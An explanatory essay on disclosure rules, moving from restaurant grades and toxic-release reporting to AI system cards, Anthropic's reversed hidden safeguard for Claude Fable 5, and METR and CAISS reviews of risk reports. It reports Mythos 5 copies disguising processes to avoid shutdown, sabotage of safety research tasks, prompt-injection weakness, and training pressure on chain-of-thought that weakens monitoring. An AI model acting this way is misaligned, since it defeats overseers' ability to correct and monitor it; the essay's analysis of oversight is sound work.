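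Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and until they did, owners there could choose whether to post their grade cards. Scores in those cities rose almost as much, by 3.25 points. Unraveling, in which diners assume the worst of any restaurant that hides its grade, could explain the rise, but owners may simply have been preparing for compulsory posting. Another reason to doubt unraveling is that B and C restaurants did not earn significantly less than A restaurants where posting was voluntary. Jin and Leslie suspect that diners took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not yet come. If so, diners were too trusting of restaurants that showed no card, much as players in the secret-number game were too trusting of complicated reports.

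### When everyone gets an A

Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten other places. San Diego had graded its restaurants since 1947. In November 2011, 8,941 restaurants there had a grade, of which eight had a B and none had a C. Inspectors had given exactly 90 points to 703 establishments and 89 points to only two.

Restaurants may well clean just enough to get an A, but few could control their scores that precisely. One inspector said of a restaurant about to score 89, "I usually warn somebody at that point." Owners could also pay for another inspection. Of 62 graded restaurants that had fallen below 90, nearly a quarter had an A within a day. In 2011, Louisville lowered the threshold for an A from 93 points to 90 and then to 85.

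New York introduced letter grades in 2010. Its grades varied widely, but a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its cleanliness later. Ho thinks the scoring system, with more than 1,200 possible violation points, was too complicated for inspectors to apply consistently. He found no discernible effect on foodborne illness. Settling grades also took inspectors away from the restaurants that posed the greatest risk.

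The letter grade was a simple summary of a complicated inspection. A diner cannot tell from an A whether the inspector was careful, or whether restaurants in the city ever get a B. Ho proposes keeping the letter and also publishing the full inspection records in machine-readable form, so that intermediaries can produce better summaries.

Los Angeles has had this problem too. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, argues that posting letters creates a much stronger temptation to adjust scores near a threshold than posting numbers would. The difference between 89 and 90 changes the letter grade, but it would hardly matter if restaurants posted the number.

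### The salmonella outbreak

The 20 percent fall in hospital admissions persuaded many governments to adopt grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly 30 jurisdictions that did so after the study appeared. Officials or commentators cited the health finding in 61 percent of the debates the paper identifies.

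Ho and his colleagues had believed it too. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, with hospital admissions as a main outcome, they noticed that admissions fluctuated too much to reliably reveal even a 20 percent effect. They wondered how the effect could have been so clear in Los Angeles, and collected more data. Jin and Leslie had used admissions from 1995 to 1999. The new admissions data went back to 1983, and a separate series of reported salmonella cases went back to 1964.

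The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the original study period. The main source appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell for years, as egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. Northern California had no comparable outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the fall in cases look like an effect of the grade cards.

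In 1998, the first year of the grade cards, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times. Ho and colleagues reran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced the cards, and found nearly the same "effect" there. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

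Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, confirmed that the fall was clear when Los Angeles was compared with central and northern California, but not when it was compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have had benefits outside Los Angeles County. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that the decline had begun well before anyone posted a card. Any spillover should also have reached other counties later than Los Angeles, where inspectors needed months to visit every restaurant, but the apparent effect showed up everywhere within the first quarter of 1998.

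The outbreak is the better explanation, but this does not prove that the cards had no health benefit. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness are rare and erratic, and the corrected estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the estimate from the longest period includes a fall of up to about 14 percent.

The findings on revenue and scores still stand, although Ho and his colleagues did not retest them. Other work supports the idea that diners respond to hygiene information when choosing where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on the site cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent compared with others. A prominent alert for the worst-scoring restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants with an alert became less likely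 to get a second one. In Fung and colleagues' terms, hygiene grades have effects, but nobody has yet shown that they are effective in preventing illness.

### Counting toxic releases

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories with at least ten full-time employees must report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on any listed chemical they handle above a threshold, usually 25,000 pounds if they make or process it and 10,000 pounds if they use it in other ways. They report how much of each chemical they released into air, water and land and how much they sent elsewhere as waste.

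The reporting duty gives neighbours, journalists and investors a number to react to, but it does not limit how much a factory may release. The database is enormous, but a local newspaper can use it to name the biggest polluter in town in one sentence.

Reported releases fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1999, counting only the chemicals and industries that the inventory covered throughout. Factories supply these figures themselves and may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so the actual change may differ. If the reported decline is accurate, it would be a remarkable success for a rule that didn't require factories to reduce their releases.

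Some of the fall was only in the reported figures, since a factory can report a lower number by switching to a more favourable formula without changing its equipment. In 1990 the National Wildlife Federation, an environmental group, contacted factories that had reported very large reductions and found that much of the change came from new reporting rules, new estimation methods or lower production rather than from pollution control.

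The thresholds have a similar effect. If a factory cuts its use of a chemical from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, it may no longer have to report that chemical, and its entire release disappears from the total. The economist Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the factories' reports with measurements from EPA air monitoring stations. For several chemicals, factories reported large drops that did not match the changes in the measurements. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had an unnatural pattern of first digits, which can be a sign that numbers were made up or carelessly rounded.

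Companies can also switch to chemicals that are not on the list. 1-Bromopropane, a solvent for cleaning metal parts, was one substitute for older solvents that factories had to report. It can damage the nervous system and may cause cancer, but factories did not have to report releases of it before 2016. Other rules had also discouraged use of the older solvents, so the inventory was at most one reason for the switch. Even a real fall in the pounds released may not mean less danger, because the headline total counts a pound of mercury the same as a pound of methanol.

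It is also hard to separate the inventory's effect from other influences on American factories. The rule was national, so there are no states without it to compare against, and there are no comparable figures from before it began. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA ran a voluntary programme to reduce 17 of the chemicals. Part of the reported decline was probably real, and disclosure probably caused some of that, but the 45 percent figure is a poor measure of both the real decline and disclosure's share of it.

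### Acting before the public does

The most persuasive evidence for the inventory is how companies responded to it, sometimes before the public had seen any national figures. In June 1988, as the first reports were coming due, the chief executive of Monsanto, a chemical company, promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992. The EPA did not publish the national data until the following year, but Monsanto's managers could already see how their number would look in a newspaper.

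Hamilton found that on the day the data came out in June 1989, the average listed company in the inventory lost about $4 million in market value. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell most went on to reduce their emissions more than others in their industries. Those companies may have had more room to improve, so the share price may not have been the cause. Still, this disclosure worked differently from a grade in a restaurant window, because relatively few people needed to read it. A few journalists and investors read the numbers, and the managers responded to them.

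Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) reviewed research on disclosure in *Disclosure* and concluded that it often has little effect on the people who receive the information but a significant effect on those who provide it. In their example, the rule on disclosing workplace chemical hazards disappointed those who hoped workers would act on the information. It seems to have influenced employers' decisions more than employees', especially where a union could interpret the documents. They expected calorie labels likewise to change what restaurants sell more than what diners order.

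One reason for this is what the review calls the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he thinks the police can hear his victim's heart beating. Disclosers may likewise overestimate how closely others are paying attention. A plant manager who imagines angry neighbours studying the inventory may cut emissions even if no neighbour has opened it. The effect could fade as disclosers learn how few people read what they write.

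New York's restaurants may be another example. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015) found that grading improved compliance with the hygiene rules but had little effect on sales. Owners might have complied because they overestimated how many customers a bad grade would drive away. But the city also waived fines for restaurants that earned an A, which gave owners a financial reason to comply even if customers ignored the grades.

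### Moral licensing

Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. People who have just done something decent sometimes feel freer to act selfishly, which psychologists call moral licensing. An adviser who admits to a conflict of interest may feel that the client has had fair warning and must now look after their own interests.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 with jars of coins. One group of participants, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers could study the jar closely and gave the estimators a written suggestion. In one version, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In a second, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the estimator did not know this. In a third, advisers had the same incentive to push guesses too high,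 but the estimator learned how they were paid.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Estimators' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who had no warning, and advisers earned more when the conflict was disclosed.

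Besides licensing, advisers may also have suggested higher figures because they expected estimators to discount them, as a seller starts high when expecting the buyer to haggle. The same three researchers reported further experiments in 2011 and found evidence for both motives. Estimators discounted biased advice better when they could see it next to unbiased advice, which suggests that a warning is more useful alongside an independent second opinion.

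These were small games among strangers, without the reputations and repeat business that restrain a real doctor or broker. They still point to a risk for any firm that publishes its own faults, including an AI company that describes a model's dangerous behaviour and releases the model anyway.

The advisers in the coin experiment could not give up the payment that biased them. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, and they did so more often when they would have to disclose it. A restaurant owner with a B can similarly avoid the embarrassment by cleaning the kitchen. Disclosure is more likely to license bad conduct when the discloser cannot remove the problem, or would find it much easier to disclose it than to fix it.

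## How one passage of the Claude Fable 5 system card changed the product

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a practice in a single passage of the system card for Claude Fable 5, and changed it within about two days. The change was about as easy for Anthropic as cleaning a kitchen is for a restaurant owner. The card has 319 pages and takes more than five hours to read. Probably very few of the model's users opened it, but those few were enough to bring about the change.

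### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with several new safeguards, most of which were visible to users. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened each request. If they detected hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice.

Anthropic treated requests about frontier model development differently. These were requests for help building the most advanced AI models, such as writing the software that trains them or designing the chips they run on. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer worse without telling the user. Anthropic mentioned three possible methods: altering the request before it reached the model, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters.

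Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open AI models, quoted Anthropic's reasons on launch day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The company feared speeding up AI development in general, and especially helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without matching safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how serious the danger was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic expected some people to ignore them.

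Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. That sounds negligible, but it may not have been for those organisations. Suppose they sent 0.1 percent of all requests, and all the affected requests came from them:

0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 0.3

About three in ten of their requests would then have received a weakened answer. The real share was probably lower, since organisations that build AI models tend to be heavy users. But many more people had reason to worry, because nobody who got a poor answer about training a model could tell whether the safeguard had caused it.

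### Two days of criticism

A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone posted the card there. Willison (2026) published *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* shortly after midnight on 10 June, crediting Jonathon Ready with highlighting the passage. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind, and he disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down other people's research.

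*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that began within hours of the release and included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the policy would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

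Lambert did not object to the visible safeguards for hacking and biology, which he found frustrating but consistent. He asked why Anthropic did not simply use a classifier for AI research too.

Anthropic soon did so. It apologised in statements to Wired and Fortune, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and revised the card on 11 June. The card's changelog lists the changes, including a new description of the safeguard and edits to two later sections that had referred to the old one.

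One of those later sections, on the model's possible welfare, describes part of how Anthropic developed the hidden safeguard. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way that looked like distress. Anthropic also described the safeguard to Mythos 5 in interviews, and the model raised concerns. Anthropic says it had resolved the central concerns by launch. Although the company had consulted the model, it evidently misjudged how human researchers would react.

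### What Anthropic changed and what it kept

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. When a request comes from a developer's own software, Anthropic blocks it by default and returns a reason. This is embedded information, because the people affected get it when it matters to them. They no longer need to have read the system card, or a blog post about it, to find out.

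Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. He also quotes a more basic objection from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. Howard argued that if the aim is to slow the most advanced research, the leading company should stop using its best model for that research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic was doing the opposite, and making the safeguard visible did not change that.

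Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms after the change. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and stop fewer harmless requests. In the revised section on safeguards, the company dropped the estimate of 0.03 percent and gave no new figure, so readers of the current card cannot tell how many more requests the new version catches.

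Whether the disclosure was effective, in Fung and colleagues' sense, depends on its purpose. Customers now know when they are getting a weaker model, so the disclosure succeeded if its purpose was to tell them what they are paying for. Its effect on safety is less clear. If Anthropic was right about probing, the developers it most wanted to stop may now find the safeguard easier to evade.

### Why the disclosure mattered

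Without the passage, outsiders might never have found the safeguard. Anthropic had designed it so that users would not notice it, and it affected very few requests. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think consumer watchdogs can rely mostly on their own product tests, but here a tester would have had to tell a deliberately weak answer from an ordinary bad one. The case supports the view that some facts about an AI model reach the public only if the company discloses them.

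The action cycle also ran unusually fast here. In about two days, readers noticed the information and complained, and Anthropic understood the complaint and changed the product. Critics could embarrass Anthropic in public, much as newspapers could embarrass factories with the Toxics Release Inventory, so customers did not have to leave. Goldman notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public little more than a week before the launch, which may have made it more sensitive to bad publicity.

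However, knowing that people might read the passage did not stop Anthropic from launching the safeguard. It changed the policy only when people objected, and would presumably have kept it if readers had missed the passage. Monsanto, by contrast, promised to cut its emissions before the public had seen any national figures.

### Where Anthropic put the information

Goldman calls the paragraph "buried", which is a little unfair to its place in the card. In the revised version, the section on new safeguards begins on page 13, the second page of the main text, and it was probably in much the same place in the original. But most people probably learned about Fable 5 from the launch announcement, which did not mention the safeguard.

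In that announcement, Anthropic said it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn". It then covered classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It also promised to tell users whenever a request went to Opus 4.8. A reader would have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden limits. The omission was almost certainly there from the start, because the only later edit Anthropic marks on the page concerns an unrelated biology experiment, and Lambert's quotation from launch day lists the same three areas.

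One sentence in the announcement was also slightly wrong. Anthropic wrote that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as the less restricted Mythos 5. But the hidden safeguard weakened answers without switching models, so the performance claim was untrue for the sessions the safeguard affected.

The 11 June version of the card's executive summary also leaves out AI development, though it mentions safeguards for "high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity". The original summary very probably left it out too, because Anthropic later listed a one-word correction to the summary but no edit on this point. A reader who relied on either short document would have missed the fact in the card that caused the most anger.

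Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard and specified that Fable 5 would not switch models. But Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had noticed the model quietly switching to a weaker one, and that Anthropic had not disclosed the switch in the documentation. The mistake is understandable, given where Anthropic had put the information. It also turned a story about a badly placed disclosure into one about a company caught hiding something, much as the message of the antidepressant warning changed as it was retold.

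### Why this passage was easy to act on

The passage was unusually plain for a system card. Readers could understand that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" without interpreting a chart or knowing what counts as a good benchmark score. The passage was also surprising, especially because Anthropic contrasted this safeguard with visible ones in the same paragraph.

It also affected the readers' own work. The people who study a system card on launch day are mostly AI researchers and software developers, some of whom build or study models for a living. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best model to help him in his profession. The usual reader of a privacy policy has much less expertise and less at stake.

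Finally, the policy was easy to reverse. Anthropic already had classifiers that sent other requests to Opus 4.8, so it could add one more category without retraining Fable 5.

Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the biology safeguard would block most biology questions, including harmless ones. But narrowing the safeguard meant teaching a classifier to separate useful research from dangerous research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported on 7 August that the company had cut the blocks by about 85 percent, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic did not spend all of the two months after launch improving the classifier. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, it had to suspend access to the model on 12 June after a US export-control directive, a separate matter.

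Other findings in the card were just as alarming but harder to act on. Two minutes after quoting the hidden safeguard, the same Hacker News commenter quoted an incident in which several copies of Mythos 5, working on maths problems, were accidentally made to share files and computing limits. They shut one another down, and some disguised their own processes to avoid being shut down. The passage is easy to understand and arguably more surprising than the one about the hidden safeguard. But the incident took nothing away from readers, and no simple setting would stop a model from behaving this way.

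Another commenter objected to a finding that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had put this finding in the executive summary, where it was much easier to find than the hidden safeguard. The company wrote that new instructions for the model in its own app had largely fixed the problem, and that it was working on better training for future models. The complaint did not lead to a comparable reversal, so prominence alone doesn't explain why one finding led to a quick change and the other did not.

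Some findings are hard to recognise as important without technical background. On page 52, Anthropic reports in one sentence that technical errors led to "accidental chain-of-thought supervision" in a small fraction of training episodes. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, and researchers read it to monitor the model's behaviour. If training rewards or punishes that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the monitoring less reliable. Anthropic adds that the same thing happened with some earlier models, which makes the news less surprising. It also could not undo the error in a finished model by changing a setting.

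### What readers may have missed

The case is a poor guide to how often readers catch something important, because a passage that nobody notices leaves no record. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch could measure how many people missed the clause about the first-born child because they had planted it themselves. Nobody has a list of the important passages in a system card against which to check what readers noticed. Fable 5 was also the most capable model the public could use, so its card probably had more readers on the first day than most cards ever do.

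The Fable 5 card itself gives an example of an error that stood for some time in earlier cards. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small language model train faster, which bears on whether AI could automate AI research. While preparing the new card, Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which distorted the results. When Anthropic repeated the test on a single type, the measured speed-up for Claude Mythos Preview rose from about 42 times to 61.

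Anthropic also found that it had printed the wrong result for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model's card gave 16.53, but the company's own analysis had produced 22.33. An attentive reader could have suspected an error, because 16.53 was also the published result for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic does not mention any outside reader reporting the error in its correction. The processor problem would have been much harder to spot from outside, since the published results alone gave little sign of it.

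## Reviewers and language models that read safety documents for others

Most people affected by an AI model will never open its system card, so they depend on others to find errors like the ones Anthropic corrected. Some reviewers have only the published documents, while METR, the evaluation nonprofit, has also read material that Anthropic did not publish. A few commentators work through nearly every card for their readers, and language models can now read a whole card at once.

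### A review from published documents

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It summarised the results in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. CAISS studied only the documentation. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested the models when the summary appeared, because the US export-control directive had taken both offline.

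CAISS found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some relied on Anthropic's own testing software or scoring methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers cannot use. The results may well be right, but readers have to take the company's word for them, as they do with a factory's own estimate of its emissions.

OpenAI and Google had similar practices. CAISS thought Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Someone reading only the new card would have had trouble noticing the omission, because nothing in the card shows that details were removed.

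CAISS was harshest about safety results that had got worse, which it said Anthropic reported quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The card reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. CAISS found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

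That criticism is only partly fair, because Anthropic had put the self-harm result in its executive summary. CAISS's own summary omits the two rates behind the sevenfold figure, which a drug facts box would give, so readers cannot tell how common the behaviour is. It also lists the hidden safeguard without mentioning that Anthropic had already made it visible. Intermediaries save their readers time by leaving things out, but they can leave out the wrong things, just as a company can.

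### METR's October review

METR reviewed a different document, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

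Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

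The reasons matter more than the verdict here, and someone who took only the word "low" from the review would miss them. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor trained the same way may be safe too, but if it is safe because it cannot do much damage, the argument for safety gets weaker with each new model.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. The examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but did not change the overall verdict, which rested mostly on the models' limited abilities. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have reached the same conclusion about the risk while trusting the monitoring too much.

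METR described its review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on the fuller internal report and did not check Anthropic's claims against the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, whereas CAISS needed nobody's permission to publish. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed.

### What access adds

Access can also reveal mistakes in how a company summarised its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic based this partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which outsiders would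 probably not have discovered from the published totals.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the fact that no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. This fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that consumer watchdogs rely mostly on their own testing. But METR also needed the report to learn what Anthropic was arguing and where the argument was weak.

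The review also seems to have affected the document. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A single well-placed reader can evidently complete the action cycle without help from the public.

A reviewer with access can also judge whether a company's redactions are misleading. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without the redactions. The public sees only the redacted version and cannot tell whether a black bar covers a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

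Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that METR's access increased in October, when six of its staff began using Anthropic's internal tools and systems with almost the same permissions as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave them company hardware and a place to work. It also gave up any veto over publishing their risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential information.

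The first results appeared on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary by Brinsa (2026), shows how the public and private reports differed. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would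 have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence was probably true, but it turned an uncertain estimate into a definite statement about which side of a threshold the company was on. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means about as little as the difference between neighbouring restaurants' scores of 89 and 90. Only someone who had read both versions could point out the change from an estimate to a definite statement.

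### Evidence the public cannot check

METR could tell the public its main conclusions but often couldn't explain why it had reached them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

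Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what to make of it. A second reviewer might therefore disagree with METR, and the redactions prevent outsiders from finding out. The public would lose little from the redactions if the evidence were clear, because any competent reviewer would report the same thing.

Cotra (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks evaluators can be useful as auditors, but that it is too early to rely on them. Financial auditors use settled methods to check standardised claims, whereas AI companies make no standardised claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and there is no accepted method for measuring that risk. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those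 tests. If the evidence stays private, outsiders have to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement, and the field cannot develop the standards that auditing needs.

Some of the evidence the evaluators saw could help competitors or attackers if published. But publishing more of it would let other specialists catch METR's mistakes, as Ho and his colleagues caught the mistake in the restaurant study once they had the data.

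Others doubt that METR is independent enough to judge Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the officials that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) disputes this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR on those grounds.

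The comparison with banks is weak because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably end the arrangement. METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, found a counting error and publicised the redactions, which is some evidence that its ties to the company have not silenced it. However, it also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in its May, October and November reviews. An honest reviewer would agree if the risk really was low, but so might a reviewer too close to the company, whatever the risk.

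### Commentators, and who pays them

Independent commentators have less access than METR but work much faster. The day after Anthropic published its August risk report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarised the changes for people in computer security. Anthropic had raised the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It had also revised its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons upward after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but was less confident in that rating than before.

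Mowshowitz works in a similar way, reading each card and concentrating on what is new. *Lazy Prices* gives this method some support, since changes in companies' reports were often a sign of trouble. But a commentator who skips familiar sections will keep missing a flaw that appears in every card.

Commentators also reword what developers publish. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* replaces Anthropic's numbered sections with headings such as "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". A reader learns from this both that something happened and that Mowshowitz thinks it was bad. Someone who wants only the facts may find that irritating, but it solves the problem that important findings can be hard to recognise. The plain sentence about "accidental chain-of-thought supervision" in the Fable 5 card gave newcomers no such help.

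Reviewing safety documents is hard to fund. A fund that finds a hidden pension debt can earn back the cost of its analysts by trading, but someone who finds a serious flaw in a system card has nothing to trade, and everyone else can read the finding for free. Simula is a publicly owned institute, METR relies on donations, and Mowshowitz publishes on Substack, where readers can pay to subscribe. None of this funding grows automatically when AI companies publish more pages.

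The workload is growing too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in October, Mowshowitz (2026) put off writing about Anthropic's newly filed share prospectus so that he would have time to read most of it, and remarked that it "repeats a lot". In the same post he reprinted a long public reply from Amodei and told readers they could rely on his summary instead. Amodei wrote in the reply that the public benefits from having people whose job is to scrutinise frontier AI companies. The public does benefit, but it mostly does not pay these people, and much of this reading now depends on a few individuals who could lose interest or burn out.

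A share listing might bring in new money for reading safety documents. If investors come to believe that a safety failure could drive away Anthropic's customers or lead to lawsuits, analysts will have a reason to read its system cards and risk reports. But they would look for risks to the share price, which may hardly be affected by a danger that is mainly to people with no connection to the company.

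### Reviews that arrive too late

Scrutiny will probably get harder if AI development speeds up. Anthropic's August report covered models as of 15 July. METR published its first review of the report 14 weeks after that date and its review of the research section two weeks later. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in the meantime, and Fable 5.2 four days after the second review.

If development doubles in speed and a review still takes 16 weeks, the newest models at publication will be ahead of the reviewed ones by what used to be 32 weeks of progress. The review may be accurate but describe models that few people still use. Close readers already worry about this. Mowshowitz commented that a one-month gap between the coverage date and publication now seems long, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

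Tests also become obsolete faster. According to ai.rud.is, the best task-based tests in Anthropic's case on automated research had saturated, which means the models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Evaluators then have to design harder tests or rely on surveys and judgement, which METR had already criticised in May. The most capable models may also be ones that a company uses internally before release, which outsiders cannot test without permission.

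Embedded evaluators could reduce the delay because they can follow the work as it happens instead of waiting for a report, but they still have to agree with the company on what they can publish. Faster AI might also help reviewers if it can do some of their reading.

### Summaries by language models

A language model removes most of the work of reading a long document, because it can process 300 pages at once and answer questions about them. Some reviewers of system cards already advise confused readers to ask one. The best evidence on how well this works comes from finance.

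Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev, of the University of Chicago, tested it in *Bloated Disclosures* (2023). They had an early ChatGPT model summarise transcripts of companies' calls with investors and the section of annual reports in which managers discuss the year's results. They did not specify a length for the summaries. They then measured how positive or negative each original and its summary were, and compared both with how the share price moved when the company released the information.

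The summaries were far shorter and had a stronger tone, so that a gloomy report became a gloomier summary. They also explained the share price movements better than the full texts did. The researchers used the amount of text that the model removed as a measure of what they called bloat:

bloat = (length of original − length of summary) ÷ length of original

A 10,000-word report that shrinks to 2,500 words has a bloat of 0.75. Companies with more bloated disclosures tended to have share prices that reflected information less efficiently, and a wider gap between what insiders and outsiders knew. Companies in complicated situations may both write more and be harder to value, so bloat may not have caused this.

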